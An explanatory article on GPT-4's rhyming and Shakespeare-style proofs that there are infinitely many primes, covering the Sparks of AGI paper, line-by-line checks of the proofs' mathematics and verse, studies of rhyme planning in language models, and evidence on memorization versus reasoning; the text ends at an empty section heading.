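# GPT-4's rhyming and Shakespearean proofs that there are infinitely many primes

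## What GPT-4 was asked, what it wrote and what it was taken to show

The American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model (a program that writes text), in March 2023. That month, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) reported several months of experiments with an early version of the model. The fourteen authors worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner. In two of their examples, GPT-4 proved an old theorem, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, once in rhyme and once as a scene in the style of Shakespeare. The researchers offered the two proofs as evidence that the model could combine mathematics with literary style, a small part of a much larger claim about general intelligence. Critics answered that the proof is in many textbooks and that the researchers had picked their examples by hand.

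### The theorem

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and the number itself divide: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. Primes get rarer as numbers grow, so it is reasonable to wonder whether they run out. Euclid showed around 300 BC that they don't. His argument takes any finite list of primes and finds a prime that is missing from it:

1. Multiply all the primes on the list together and add 1. Call the result N.
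2. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides N.
3. Every whole number above 1 has at least one prime factor (if the number is prime, the factor is the number itself). So N has one.
4. By step 2, that prime factor is not on the list.

The list could have been any finite list of primes, so no finite list contains them all.

For the list 2, 3, 5, multiplying the primes and adding 1 gives N = 31. Dividing 31 by 2, 3 or 5 leaves a remainder of 1, so none of its prime factors are on the list. Here 31 is itself prime, but the argument requires only that some prime not on the list divides N.

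Many textbooks present the same argument as a proof by contradiction. If the list contained every prime, N would need a prime factor (step 3) but could not have one (step 2). GPT-4 used this form both times.

### The model and its first users

OpenAI trained GPT-4 mainly on one narrow task. This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a radio programme about the Microsoft experiments, explained it roughly like this: the program receives a line of text with the last word missing, predicts the word, and adjusts its internal arithmetic according to whether the prediction was right. GPT-4 writes by repeating this prediction. Sébastien Bubeck, the paper's lead author, said in Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) that the user supplies a partial text and the model adds words one by one, each becoming part of the text it continues. Nobody programs in rules for rhyme or proof,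 so GPT-4 acquired whatever ability it has in either through training.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by May 2023, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times, and its researchers saw the model months before the public did. The first demonstration at Microsoft's headquarters took place in September 2022. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research and a co-author of the paper, recalls in *First Contact* that he used the system, then codenamed Davinci3, daily for more than six months before its release. A limited number of colleagues got access shortly after the demonstration and signed nondisclosure agreements. A small group met every Friday in a conference room to compare what they had seen.

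Some of them began as sceptics. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician in the group, told This American Life about the time he and his wife, a psychologist, met a mathematics professor in the street. The professor described his current research in terms that meant nothing to her. To amuse herself, she replied that he was basically looking at "the Johnson graph", a phrase she had picked up from Eldan. She happened to be exactly right, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan thought language models were also producing the right words for the context without understanding them, a possibility the experiments had to rule out. He gave up that view after many long conversations with GPT-4 about advanced mathematics.

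### The two prompts and the two answers

*An Euclidean coincidence* (Mishra, 2023) prints both prompts and both answers in full. The coincidence is that Mishra had given ChatGPT, OpenAI's earlier and weaker chatbot, the same task a few months before, and was surprised to read that Microsoft's researchers had thought of it too.

The first prompt was a question, "Can you write a proof that there are infinitely many primes", plus a condition, "with every line that rhymes". GPT-4 answered in sixteen lines, laid out as eight couplets. It begins by accepting the request ("Yes, I think I can, / Though it might take a clever plan") and then credits Euclid. The third couplet supposes a finite list of primes from which none is missing. The fourth has the key step:

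> Multiply them all together,
> And add one, just to be clever.

GPT-4 then writes that the resulting number has no prime factors, but that every number is divisible by a prime, and concludes that "our finite list needs eviction". It states the theorem in the final couplet.

For the second, the researchers typed "Write a proof of the fact that there are infinitely many primes" and told the model to "do it in the style of a Shakespeare play", as "a dialogue between two parties arguing over the proof". GPT-4 named its speakers First Party and Second Party and gave them three speeches each, again in verse, although this prompt had not mentioned rhyme. First Party opens with "Thou dost not understand, my friend" and declares that the primes have no upper end. Second Party asks how anyone could be sure. First Party tells the other to assume a largest prime, P, and promises to build a larger number,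 Q. When Second Party challenges this too, First Party explains that Q is made by multiplying all the primes from 2 up to P and adding one. Second Party concedes and finishes the proof, reasoning that no smaller prime can divide Q, that Q must therefore be prime, and that P was not the last prime.

Both texts are recognisably Euclid's proof, though both have slips, some in the mathematics and some in the verse. The Shakespeare prompt has since become a standard test. Prompt Engineering Guide's *Proof of Infinite Primes in Shakespeare Style* lists it among prompts for testing language models and includes code for sending it to GPT-4.

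### The argument that the examples served

Researchers usually test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In the podcast, Bubeck gave two reasons for not relying on them. They were too easy for GPT-4 and, more importantly here, nobody at Microsoft knew exactly what text OpenAI had used for training, so that text might have included the questions and answers. His example was BIG-bench, a large suite of tests from Google. Its makers had put a hidden code in the files as a safeguard, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. Bubeck concluded that the training data included all of BIG-bench. Reproducing the code shows only that the data included some text containing it, but that is enough to make BIG-bench unreliable as a test of GPT-4.

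Exams written for people had a different defect. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers, and on the Amazon one it scored higher than every human user of the website that hosted it. Bubeck thought a headline saying GPT-4 was fit for a job at Amazon would be misleading, because such interviews don't test for things that are true of any human candidate. For example, they don't test whether the candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 started each session with no memory of the last.

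Sharick's *Paper Review* (2023), a set of university slides on the paper, describes the team's approach as closer to traditional psychology than to machine learning, with the researchers inventing new and difficult questions to try to show that GPT-4 "goes far beyond memorization". For example, they asked GPT-4 to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that the pile would stand. GPT-4 put the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and the laptop on top of them. ChatGPT had suggested balancing the eggs on the nail.

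One group of the tasks combined fields that people rarely combine. Sharick lists three under "integrative ability": a program that draws random pictures in the style of Kandinsky, a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for US president, and the Shakespearean proof, which combines literature and mathematics. The ability to combine different fields and apply knowledge from one to another was considered a key measure of intelligence.

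Laid out in steps, the argument runs something like this:

1. The training data may contain the standard tests, so a high score on them cannot separate ability from memory. A fair test has to use tasks that the training data is unlikely to contain.
2. Odd combinations of skills from distant fields are tasks of this kind.
3. A model that does well on such a combination, without having seen an answer to it, must have a real command of each skill and must be able to join them.
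4. GPT-4 did well on many such combinations, the two proofs among them.
5. Therefore GPT-4 has a flexible command of concepts and skills that goes beyond memory.

The paper may not have put its argument in quite these terms, but the reconstruction makes it easier to see which premise each objection challenges. The objection that Euclid's proof is in every textbook mostly challenges the third. Euclid's proof and Shakespeare's style were both famous, and only the combination was unusual, so perhaps combining them takes a good ear and a good memory but not much mathematics. No one at Microsoft suggested that GPT-4 had discovered the argument, and the rhyming proof names Euclid in its third line. The complaint that the examples were hand-picked challenges the fourth premise, as does any mistake in the proofs. Mishra's coincidence counts slightly against the second, since at least one other person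 had independently thought of asking a chatbot for the same combination.

The paper's main claim was that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system. Sharick quotes the paper as defining AGI by broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above human level. Schreiner, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, quotes the researchers' statement that they did not mean that GPT-4 was perfect at what it did, or close to doing everything a person can do, or that it had "inner motivation and goals". In mathematics they placed it well below the experts. They also expected some readers to suspect that GPT-4 merely improvises well, and hoped to leave them wondering "how much more there is to true understanding than on-the-fly improvisation". A poem about primes is not enough to support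 the claim about AGI, and the researchers didn't present it as enough. It was one of a great many examples in a 155-page paper.

### How Bubeck told the story

Bubeck presented the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 22 March 2023, the date given in Karlstad University's *Is ChatGTP intelligent?*. The talk was titled "First Contact", as in a first meeting with aliens. The question for discussion was whether "artificial INTELLIGENCE has arrived" (capitals in the original), according to the abstract in MIT CSAIL's *First Contact*.

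Most people who read about the prime-number example in the press know it through a remark from this talk, which Cade Metz reported in the New York Times on 16 May 2023. His story brought the paper back into the news two months after it came out, as Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) noted. Metz wrote that asking for a rhyming proof was one of the first things Bubeck and his colleagues did with GPT-4, and that the result impressed Bubeck so much, both as mathematics and as language, that he struggled to understand what he was dealing with. Bubeck told the MIT audience, "At that point, I was like: What is going on?"

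Bubeck presented the poem about 19 minutes into the talk, according to a published list of time marks for the recording. It came after examples on common sense and on theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe), and it opened the part on how to test intelligence. It seems to have served as an introduction to that problem. The phrase "one of the first things" describes the order of the experiments, months earlier, not the order of the talk.

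Bubeck gave a more measured account of those first weeks in the podcast that Microsoft Research released the day after the talk. The host, Ashley Llorens, asked him when the model had truly surprised him. Bubeck said the team had started as anyone would, with mathematical questions, puzzles and some analysis of poetry. Each time, they were left thinking "maybe it's out there on the internet", and that perhaps GPT-4 was matching patterns and picking up a bit of structure rather than showing real intelligence.

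A drawing changed his mind. He woke one night and asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers. His young daughter loved unicorns, and he was fairly sure that nobody had ever put a TikZ unicorn online. GPT-4's code drew a crude animal with an oval body, rectangles for legs and a small yellow triangle for a horn. Ece Kamar, a co-author, told This American Life that her first thought was that the model had memorized a pink unicorn from somewhere. So the researchers deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add the horn back, which it did, placing it on the head.

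The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other. A person can be astonished by a poem and still suspect that it was drawn from existing text. Bubeck also did not mention the prime-number proofs in the podcast, where the poetry he discussed was the analysis of existing poems. Still, a famous theorem in rhyme is very close to the kind of material that he said had left him unsure. With the unicorn, the researchers could change the drawing in a way that no stored copy would match and see whether GPT-4 could still handle it. Asking for the same theorem again as a Shakespeare scene is a weaker check, because it changes the style of the answer but not the mathematics.

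## The mathematics and the rhymes, checked line by line

GPT-4's two proofs are both correct in outline, but they leave out the same step. The Shakespearean one also includes a claim that is true only under the argument's assumptions.

### The rhyming proof

Five of the poem's eight couplets carry the argument. "Near" marks a rhyme that matches only in part.

| Rhyme words | Content | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|
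| can / plan | Acceptance of the request | Full |
| proof / aloof | Credit to Euclid | Full |
| list / missed | Assumption of a finite list with every prime on it | Full |
| together / clever | The product of the list, plus 1 | Near |
| number / wonder | Claim that the result has no prime factors | Near |
| prime / time | Claim that every number has a prime factor | Full |
| contradiction / eviction | The contradiction, and rejection of the list | Full |
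| primes / lines | The theorem | Near |

The steps come in the right order and the conclusion follows from them. The gap is between "together / clever" and "number / wonder", where GPT-4 says that the new number has no prime factors but doesn't say why. Caldwell gives the reason in one clause in *Euclid's Proof of the Infinitude of Primes (c. 300 BC)*. A prime that divided both the product and the product plus 1 would have to divide their difference, which is 1, and no prime divides 1.

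That clause is the only place where it matters that the number added is 1. If GPT-4 had written "add two", the poem would read just as smoothly but the proof would be wrong, because 2 × 3 × 5 + 2 is 32, and its only prime factor is 2, which is already on the list. Readers who know the proof will fill the gap without noticing it, but nobody else could learn from the poem why the trick works. The phrase "every number has a prime" is a smaller slip, since it isn't true of 1, but it does no harm here because the new number is always larger than 1.

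GPT-4 also attributes this proof by contradiction to Euclid, whose proof did not have that form. Siegmund-Schultze goes through the original in *Euclid's Proof of the Infinitude of Primes*. Euclid takes three primes, A, B and C, which stand for any finite collection, finds the smallest number that all three divide, and adds 1. If the result is prime, it is a new prime. If it isn't, some prime G divides it, and G is also new, because if it were A, B or C it would have to divide 1.

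Euclid uses a contradiction in one small step, where G would have to divide 1, but he never supposes that A, B and C are all the primes. Siegmund-Schultze argues that Euclid cannot have assumed this silently either, because someone who had assumed a complete list would not go on to treat "the new number is prime" as an open possibility.

Attributing a proof by contradiction to Euclid is a very common mistake. Michael Hardy and Catherine Woodgold's 2009 article "Prime Simplicity" collects examples, and Dawson's *The Infinitude of the Primes* (2015) notes that the article's list of sources with errors about Euclid's proof includes many by eminent number theorists. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy still described the proof this way in 1940. The mistake therefore counts for little against GPT-4, though it does suggest that GPT-4's version of the proof came from modern textbooks and not from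 the *Elements*.

### The Shakespearean proof

In the dialogue, Q is one more than the product of all the primes up to P, the supposed largest. Second Party concludes that Q "must be a prime, my dear", because no smaller prime divides it. GPT-4 again doesn't mention that dividing Q by any of these primes leaves a remainder of 1, but the conclusion is right under the assumption that P is the largest prime. If there are no primes beyond those up to P, and none of them divides Q, then Q has no prime factor smaller than itself and must be prime. Since Q is larger than P, this contradicts the assumption.

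Outside the assumption, the claim about Q is false. University of York's *Euclid's proof that there are an infinite number of primes* includes a list of worked cases. Starting from 2 and taking in one more prime each time, the product plus 1 comes to 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2311, and all five are prime. A reader who stopped there could easily believe that the recipe always produces a prime. The next case is

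2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30031 = 59 × 509.

With P = 13, Q is not prime, and Second Party's reason also fails, since 59 and 509 are both smaller than 30031. The theorem still holds, because 59 and 509 are primes larger than 13. Caldwell calls the belief that Q must be prime "a common mistake", and course notes from UC Riverside use the same counterexample to warn against it.

The line is less clearly an error. G. H. Hardy took the same step in a 1908 textbook, writing that the new number "is therefore itself prime". Siegmund-Schultze defends the logic, since a false assumption can correctly lead to any conclusion, including an absurd one. But he calls the wording a "pedagogical error" because an inexperienced student will take the absurd conclusion for a fact. Hardy seems to have come to agree. In the 1938 edition he wrote instead that the new number is either prime or divisible by a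 prime larger than those on the list.

GPT-4's version deserves about the same verdict, perhaps a slightly harsher one. Hardy added at once that the result was contrary to the hypothesis, but Second Party introduces the result with "I see it now, it's crystal clear" and mentions the assumption about P only three lines later. The rhyming proof is better mathematics because it avoids this problem. GPT-4 never calls the new number prime there, and instead sets "no prime factors" against "every number has a prime".

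A human-written poem, Math with Bad Drawings' *A Fight with Euclid* (2013), had already handled the same point more carefully. Its narrator, arguing with Euclid over tea, says that a number q isn't prime, then reasons that it has no factors and so "must be prime". Euclid objects, "It can't be both at once!" This makes the primality of q openly one half of a contradiction. The quarrel is also the proof, since Euclid has pretended to take the narrator's side to show where it leads. The Microsoft researchers had asked GPT-4 for two parties "arguing over the proof", but its pair hardly argue. Second Party asks three questions, complains that the proof is "not yet fairly won", and then finishes it for the other side.

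Some of the dialogue's wording is loose as well. First Party promises a Q that is "One larger than 'P'", which a listener could take to mean P + 1, but that is even, and so not prime, for every prime P above 2. Later the instruction is to "add a one onto the end", which taken literally turns 30030 into 300301. This also happens to work, because 300301 is ten times 30030 plus 1 and so leaves a remainder of 1 on division by every prime up to 13. "Purport", which GPT-4 uses to rhyme with "short", means to claim something, often falsely.

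### The verse

The first prompt asked for "every line that rhymes", but by a strict standard ten of GPT-4's sixteen lines rhyme. Two of the three near rhymes fall on the central step of the proof. The third is the closing pair, "primes" and "lines", which is odd because the prompt itself rhymes "primes" with "rhymes" and GPT-4 used the word "rhyming" just before the end. The metre also varies, from five syllables in the opening line to eleven in "That divides it, it's just a matter of time".

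The dialogue is much more regular. Thirty of its thirty-two lines have exactly eight syllables, and they rhyme in couplets except for one group of four, where only "watertight" and "sight" match. The other two lines, which end in "indivisible" and "impossible", have ten syllables. But Shakespeare wrote most of his dramatic verse in unrhymed lines of ten syllables with five beats. He used short rhymed lines mainly for songs and for characters such as witches and fairies.

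The old-fashioned grammar also stops early. "Thou dost", "dost thou" and "canst thou" all come in the first six lines, and after that the speakers use modern English with an occasional "my friend". GPT-4 produced competent light verse with some Shakespearean vocabulary at the start, which could reasonably disappoint someone who wanted a pastiche of the plays.

### ChatGPT on the same task

These faults look smaller next to ChatGPT's three attempts at the theorem in February 2023, which Mishra prints in *ChatGPT3 writes a Mathematical Proof (in verse)*.

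In the first, ChatGPT supposes a largest prime P, multiplies it by itself to get N, and says that N + 1 "must also be prime" because it is "a product of just two, at a time". Mishra singled out the last phrase as making no sense. The more serious error is that ChatGPT squared one prime instead of multiplying all the primes together. If P = 7, N + 1 is 50, which is 2 × 5 × 5 and so has no new prime factor. GPT-4's claim about Q holds under its assumption, but ChatGPT gave no valid reason for its claim about N + 1.

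Mishra asked for a correction and got a poem about the theorem with no proof in it. He objected ("That's not a proof"), and ChatGPT's third attempt, which began "Oh, I see! A proof in verse form you say", is roughly right. It multiplies the listed primes, adds 1, and concludes that some prime outside the list must divide the result, which is closer to Euclid's reasoning than either of GPT-4's proofs. Like those proofs, it omits the step that dividing the result by any listed prime leaves a remainder of 1. It also describes the list as infinite immediately before supposing that it is finite. The rhymes fail at the end, where "finite" is paired with "diminish" and "proof" with "proof". Mishra called the rhymes "dumb and lazy".

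The older model reached the argument only after two failures and some prodding, and then the rhyme suffered. GPT-4's published answers combine proof and verse far better. The comparison is informal because the prompts differed and there were only three attempts.

### How language models find their rhymes

Rhyming seems to require foresight, because GPT-4 writes one word at a time and a line that ends in "eviction" has to make sense as a whole. A model could improvise, starting the line without an ending in mind and choosing a rhyming word when it gets there, or it could plan, choosing the rhyming word first and writing towards it. Researchers have since looked inside language models to see which they do. The studies that follow used models other than GPT-4, so they apply to it only by analogy.

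In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They broke its internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these features affected one another. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

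They found the opposite. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. Making the same change anywhere else in the text had no effect. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words before the planned word, helping to produce "like", which sets up the comparison.

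In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the researchers' planted word 70% of the time. This measures how well the model can write towards a planted word, not how often it picks one in advance unaided. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half the poems they studied. In the rest, either their tools missed the plan or there was none. They also describe their examples as selected successes, and say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

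Later results on openly available models are more mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ameisen also worked on the Claude study. They counted something as planning only if the model represented the coming word in a way that caused it to appear, and that representation also shaped the words leading up to it.

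Researchers gave the models 985 first lines, newly generated so that the models could not have memorized the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page". It seems to have begun the second line without much of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line caused it to take the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

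When the researchers replaced that sound with another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. To test whether the models had prepared for the rhyme, the researchers cut off the last word and had the model supply it again with the new sound still applied. The model reached the new rhyme about as often from the original line as from the line written with the new rhyme in place, so the rewritten line had not led up to the rhyme any better. There were a few small-scale exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

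Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more generous conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, which tested 23 open models and reported planning in models as small as 1 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity over many lines with one rhyme sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference at a single point at the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They also took second lines the models had written, removed the last word and the whole first line, and had the models fill in the ending. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the remaining words did favour that rhyme.

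In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) searched four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters for a plan at the line break, where the Claude study had found one. Planting a word there had a strong effect, but not on the rhyme. In one model, the planted word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the planted word and "out" kept the poem's rhyme.

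Jacopin then replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem identical except for one rhyme word. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only one of the four models rhymed well enough for this test. Jacopin says he did not recover the planning result at this scale, but he does not claim to have refuted it.

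These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Maar and colleagues got their consistent effect on rhymes by changing activity at the last word of the first line. A model that only refers back to that word when it needs a rhyme would also respond to the change, and Jacopin would find nothing stored at the line break. But this doesn't explain why the words leading up to the rhyme changed too, so small models may still do some planning. The evidence that a model writes a whole line towards a word it has already chosen is strongest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only commercial model among them.

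Rhyme is therefore weak evidence of planning, because a model can rhyme more often than not with very little planning. GPT-4's lines could support either account. In several of them, the mathematical content ends before the rhyme word, and a stock phrase completes the line: "just to be clever", "oh wonder", "it's just a matter of time". Improvising the rhyme late would produce such padding, but people who plan their rhymes also pad their lines. In "none have been missed", however, the rhyme word expresses the assumption on which the whole proof depends.

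A model that plans its rhymes does not necessarily plan its proof. The plan that Lindsey and colleagues found covered a single line. GPT-4's poem has to maintain an assumption from the third couplet until the seventh, where GPT-4 rejects it, and none of these experiments tested anything that long.

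## Was the proof remembered or reasoned out?

In March 2023, the month the paper came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered why the rhyming proof had impressed the researchers so much. He argued that the training data contains the proof many times over, so GPT-4 only had to turn known text into a rhyming poem, which is easy for it. He added that getting it to write a poem that doesn't rhyme would be harder. GPT-4 rhymed the Shakespearean proof without being asked to, which lends some support to that remark.

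GPT-4 could have remembered the proof, the style, or the combination of the two, and the case for memory is not equally strong for each. It is very strong for the proof, because Euclid's argument is all over the web and GPT-4 gave it in the modern form that textbooks use. GPT-4 learned the style from examples, as any human writer of pastiche does, and that doesn't count against the poem.

Bubeck's own account of GPT-4's limits also makes it unlikely that the model worked out the proof itself. In the Microsoft Research podcast, he said that he tries to come up with a whole plan when he does mathematics, and that GPT-4 could not do this. His example was changing one digit in a sum like 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 so that the result changes in a specified way. Solving this requires trying out the digits and seeing what each change would do. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random and, when that failed,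 kept making mistakes to justify the first one. Multiplying all the primes and adding 1 is a strange thing to do unless one can already see where it leads, which is the kind of planning Bubeck said GPT-4 lacked.

That leaves the combination, which the researchers had counted on to be unusual.

### The combination was already online

Mishra (2010), in *The infinity of primes (proof as poem)*, put the same proof into about eighty lines of rhyming verse thirteen years before GPT-4 did. He was one of several bloggers writing poems about mathematics and biology at the time. The 2013 poem from Math with Bad Drawings, which the magazine *At Right Angles* reprinted, is a rhymed argument between two speakers over the same theorem. That is most of what the second prompt asked for. The Shakespearean style seems to have been the only new part of what the Microsoft researchers requested.

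None of this shows that GPT-4 copied either poem. GPT-4 and Mishra do both rhyme "list" with "missed", and the Shakespearean dialogue and the 2013 poem both use P for the supposed largest prime and Q for the product plus 1. But English has few good rhymes for "list", "missed" is an obvious choice in a proof about an incomplete list, and mathematicians commonly use the letters P and Q. None of GPT-4's other seven rhyme pairs occurs in Mishra's poem.

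The differences in the mathematics are stronger evidence against copying. Mishra explains that dividing the new number by any listed prime leaves a remainder of 1, then treats the cases where the new number is prime and where it is composite separately. The 2013 poem also mentions the remainder. GPT-4 left the remainder out both times and never separated the two cases. If it had been reproducing either poem, it would probably have kept the remainder, because the proof depends on it.

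### Is rewriting a proof a skill?

One reply to Mowshowitz is that turning a proof into verse while keeping it correct takes some understanding. Mishra's experience supports this. He wrote his first draft from memory, then looked up published proofs and found that he had made "subtle but critical mistakes". He had to repair the poem, and he says that writing it helped him learn the proof. ChatGPT's training data presumably included many copies of Euclid's proof, yet its first attempt at a verse version got the key step wrong.

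Remembering the proof is not enough to put it into verse correctly, but GPT-4's success doesn't require a full understanding of it. GPT-4 had to keep a handful of steps in order while changing the words, and it left out the reason for adding 1. This omission doesn't show whether it understood that step, since a writer could drop the step to save space or fail to notice it was missing because they didn't understand it.

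There is better evidence that GPT-4 could combine skills in ways it had not seen. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) observed that the number of possible combinations of skills grows much faster than any collection of text. They listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. For each question, they picked several skills and one topic at random, and the model had to use all the skills in a few sentences on that topic.

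For one question, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about duelling that showed self-serving bias, metaphor, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (an inference from what is true of most members of a group). It wrote as a duellist whose victory in "this dance with steel" was as certain as an object's fall, and who could lose only because of uneven ground. Its first answer had four sentences, and it corrected the length when asked to check. The researchers took the test themselves and needed over seven minutes per question at this level.

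To estimate how many combinations a model could have met in training, they multiplied three quantities:

(frequency of a skill)^k × (frequency of a topic) × (number of sentences in the training text)

Here k is the number of skills, and the result is an upper estimate of the average number of passages in the training text for each combination of k skills and a topic. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so the researchers used RedPajama, a large public text collection. Their upper estimates were 0.0144 for the frequency of a skill, 0.0022 for the frequency of a topic and 50 billion for the number of sentences. They reported results for five and six skills, and the rest of the middle column below comes from the same formula. The last column gives the share of GPT-4's answers that earned full marks in the strictest version of the test, which left out common skills and gave no credit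 for a skill if the answer named it.

| Skills combined | Passages per combination, at most | GPT-4's full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 23,000 | 95% |
| 3 | about 330 | 66% |
| 4 | about 5 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% |

With five skills, at most 7 in 100 combinations would have appeared in training, but GPT-4 got full marks on 12 in 100. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, more than a third of its successes must have been on new combinations. With six skills, nearly all of its successes must have been on new combinations.

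The calculation assumes that skills appear in text independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. The samples were also small. Each level started with 100 questions, and leaving out every question with a common skill would remove about two thirds of those with six skills, so the 8% probably represents two or three answers. GPT-4 also graded the answers, and the researchers spot-checked the grades.

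Still, the result makes it plausible that GPT-4 composed its poem afresh. It doesn't establish this, because a proof in rhyme combines roughly two skills, and at two skills the formula allows for thousands of earlier examples. A rhyming proof is surely much rarer than an average pair on the list, but Mishra's poem shows that at least one already existed. The test also doesn't show where the proof came from. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose skills that would have appeared in every model's training data, so they were testing whether a model could combine familiar skills, not whether it could work out an argument.

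### Changing the theorem

A better test is to change the theorem slightly so that the familiar proof no longer quite fits. A solver who understands Euclid's method can adapt it where possible and recognize where it fails.

Take the primes that leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4, which mathematicians call primes of the form 4k + 3. The first few are 3, 7, 11, 19 and 23. There are infinitely many of these too, and a modified version of Euclid's proof shows it:

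1. Take any finite list of such primes. Multiply them together, multiply the result by 4, and subtract 1. Call this number N.
2. N leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4. It is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves a remainder of either 1 or 3.
3. If two numbers each leave a remainder of 1, so does their product, because (4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1. If all of N's prime factors left 1, N would leave 1 as well. It leaves 3, so at least one of its prime factors has the form 4k + 3.
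4. Every prime on the list divides N + 1, so none of them divides N. The prime factor from step 3 is therefore new.

For the list 3, 7, 11, N is 4 × 231 − 1 = 923, which is 13 × 71. The factor 13 is 4 × 3 + 1, so it doesn't qualify, but 71 is 4 × 17 + 3 and is not on the list.

Someone reciting Euclid's proof out of habit would add 1 here instead of subtracting it. That ruins the argument, since 4 × 3 + 1 is 13, which has no prime factor of the right kind. The variant therefore tests whether the solver understands why the 1 is there, which GPT-4's poems don't explain. But it is a standard exercise in number theory courses, so a model may have memorized this proof as well.

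The obvious adaptation of the proof fails for primes that end in 7, although the case looks equally easy. Multiplying the primes on the list together, then multiplying by 10 and adding 7, gives another number that ends in 7, but that number need not have a prime factor that ends in 7. If the list contains only 17, the result is 177, which is 3 × 59, so the method produces no new prime ending in 7.

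The argument fails at step 3 because numbers ending in 3 and 9 can multiply to give one ending in 7. By contrast, numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 can never multiply to give one that leaves 3. There are in fact infinitely many primes ending in 7, but this follows from a theorem that Dirichlet proved in 1837 using much more advanced methods than Euclid's.

In *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, the number theorist Buzzard (2024) reports that ChatGPT would "happily rattle off" some variant of Euclid's proof when asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes. When asked about primes ending in 7, it tried to generalise that proof and argued confidently that 10 times the product plus 7 must have a prime factor ending in 7. Buzzard thought it might even try the same strategy on even numbers ending in 7, which don't exist.

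His article came out in 2024, but he consulted its web sources in April 2023, so he was probably describing ChatGPT as it was shortly after the Microsoft paper. He gives no counts and doesn't say which version he used, so his observation is informal and may not apply to GPT-4. He also compares the mistake to one that a first-year undergraduate might make. A student who overconfidently applies a familiar method without knowing its limits is not purely reciting.

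Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, measured this kind of mistake more systematically. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions, one simple and one hard, of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems. The original method still worked on the simple version but not on the hard one, even though the hard one's wording stayed as close to the original as possible. Both versions had new answers, so a model that repeated a memorized answer would be wrong.

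The researchers tested eighteen models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of them: GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet; and o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Original | Simple rewrite | Hard rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.0 | 55.2 | 34.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
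| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

GPT-4-turbo lost less than two points on the simple rewrites, so it can't have been relying much on stored answers. It lost over twenty on the hard ones, but part of that drop came from the added difficulty rather than from memory.

Huang and colleagues read samples of wrong answers to estimate how many came from memorized methods. One original problem asked for the chance that three people picked at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The harder version had the three give presentations in a set order and asked for the chance that the second presenter was sitting next to both the first and the third, which is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in ten of twenty trials, and in about three of those it reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12. From twenty errors per model, the researchers estimated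 that memorized methods caused 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors and 40% of o1-mini's. The share was higher for o1-mini, the stronger model, because it made fewer errors of other kinds.

If the GPT-4 of early 2023 resembled GPT-4-turbo, it had probably learned Euclid's proof as a method, so the choice between remembering and reasoning is too simple. It could reword the proof and apply the method to new numbers, but it might also have applied the method where it fails. Microsoft tested it only on the one theorem where the method was certain to work.

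### Theorems that nobody had proved

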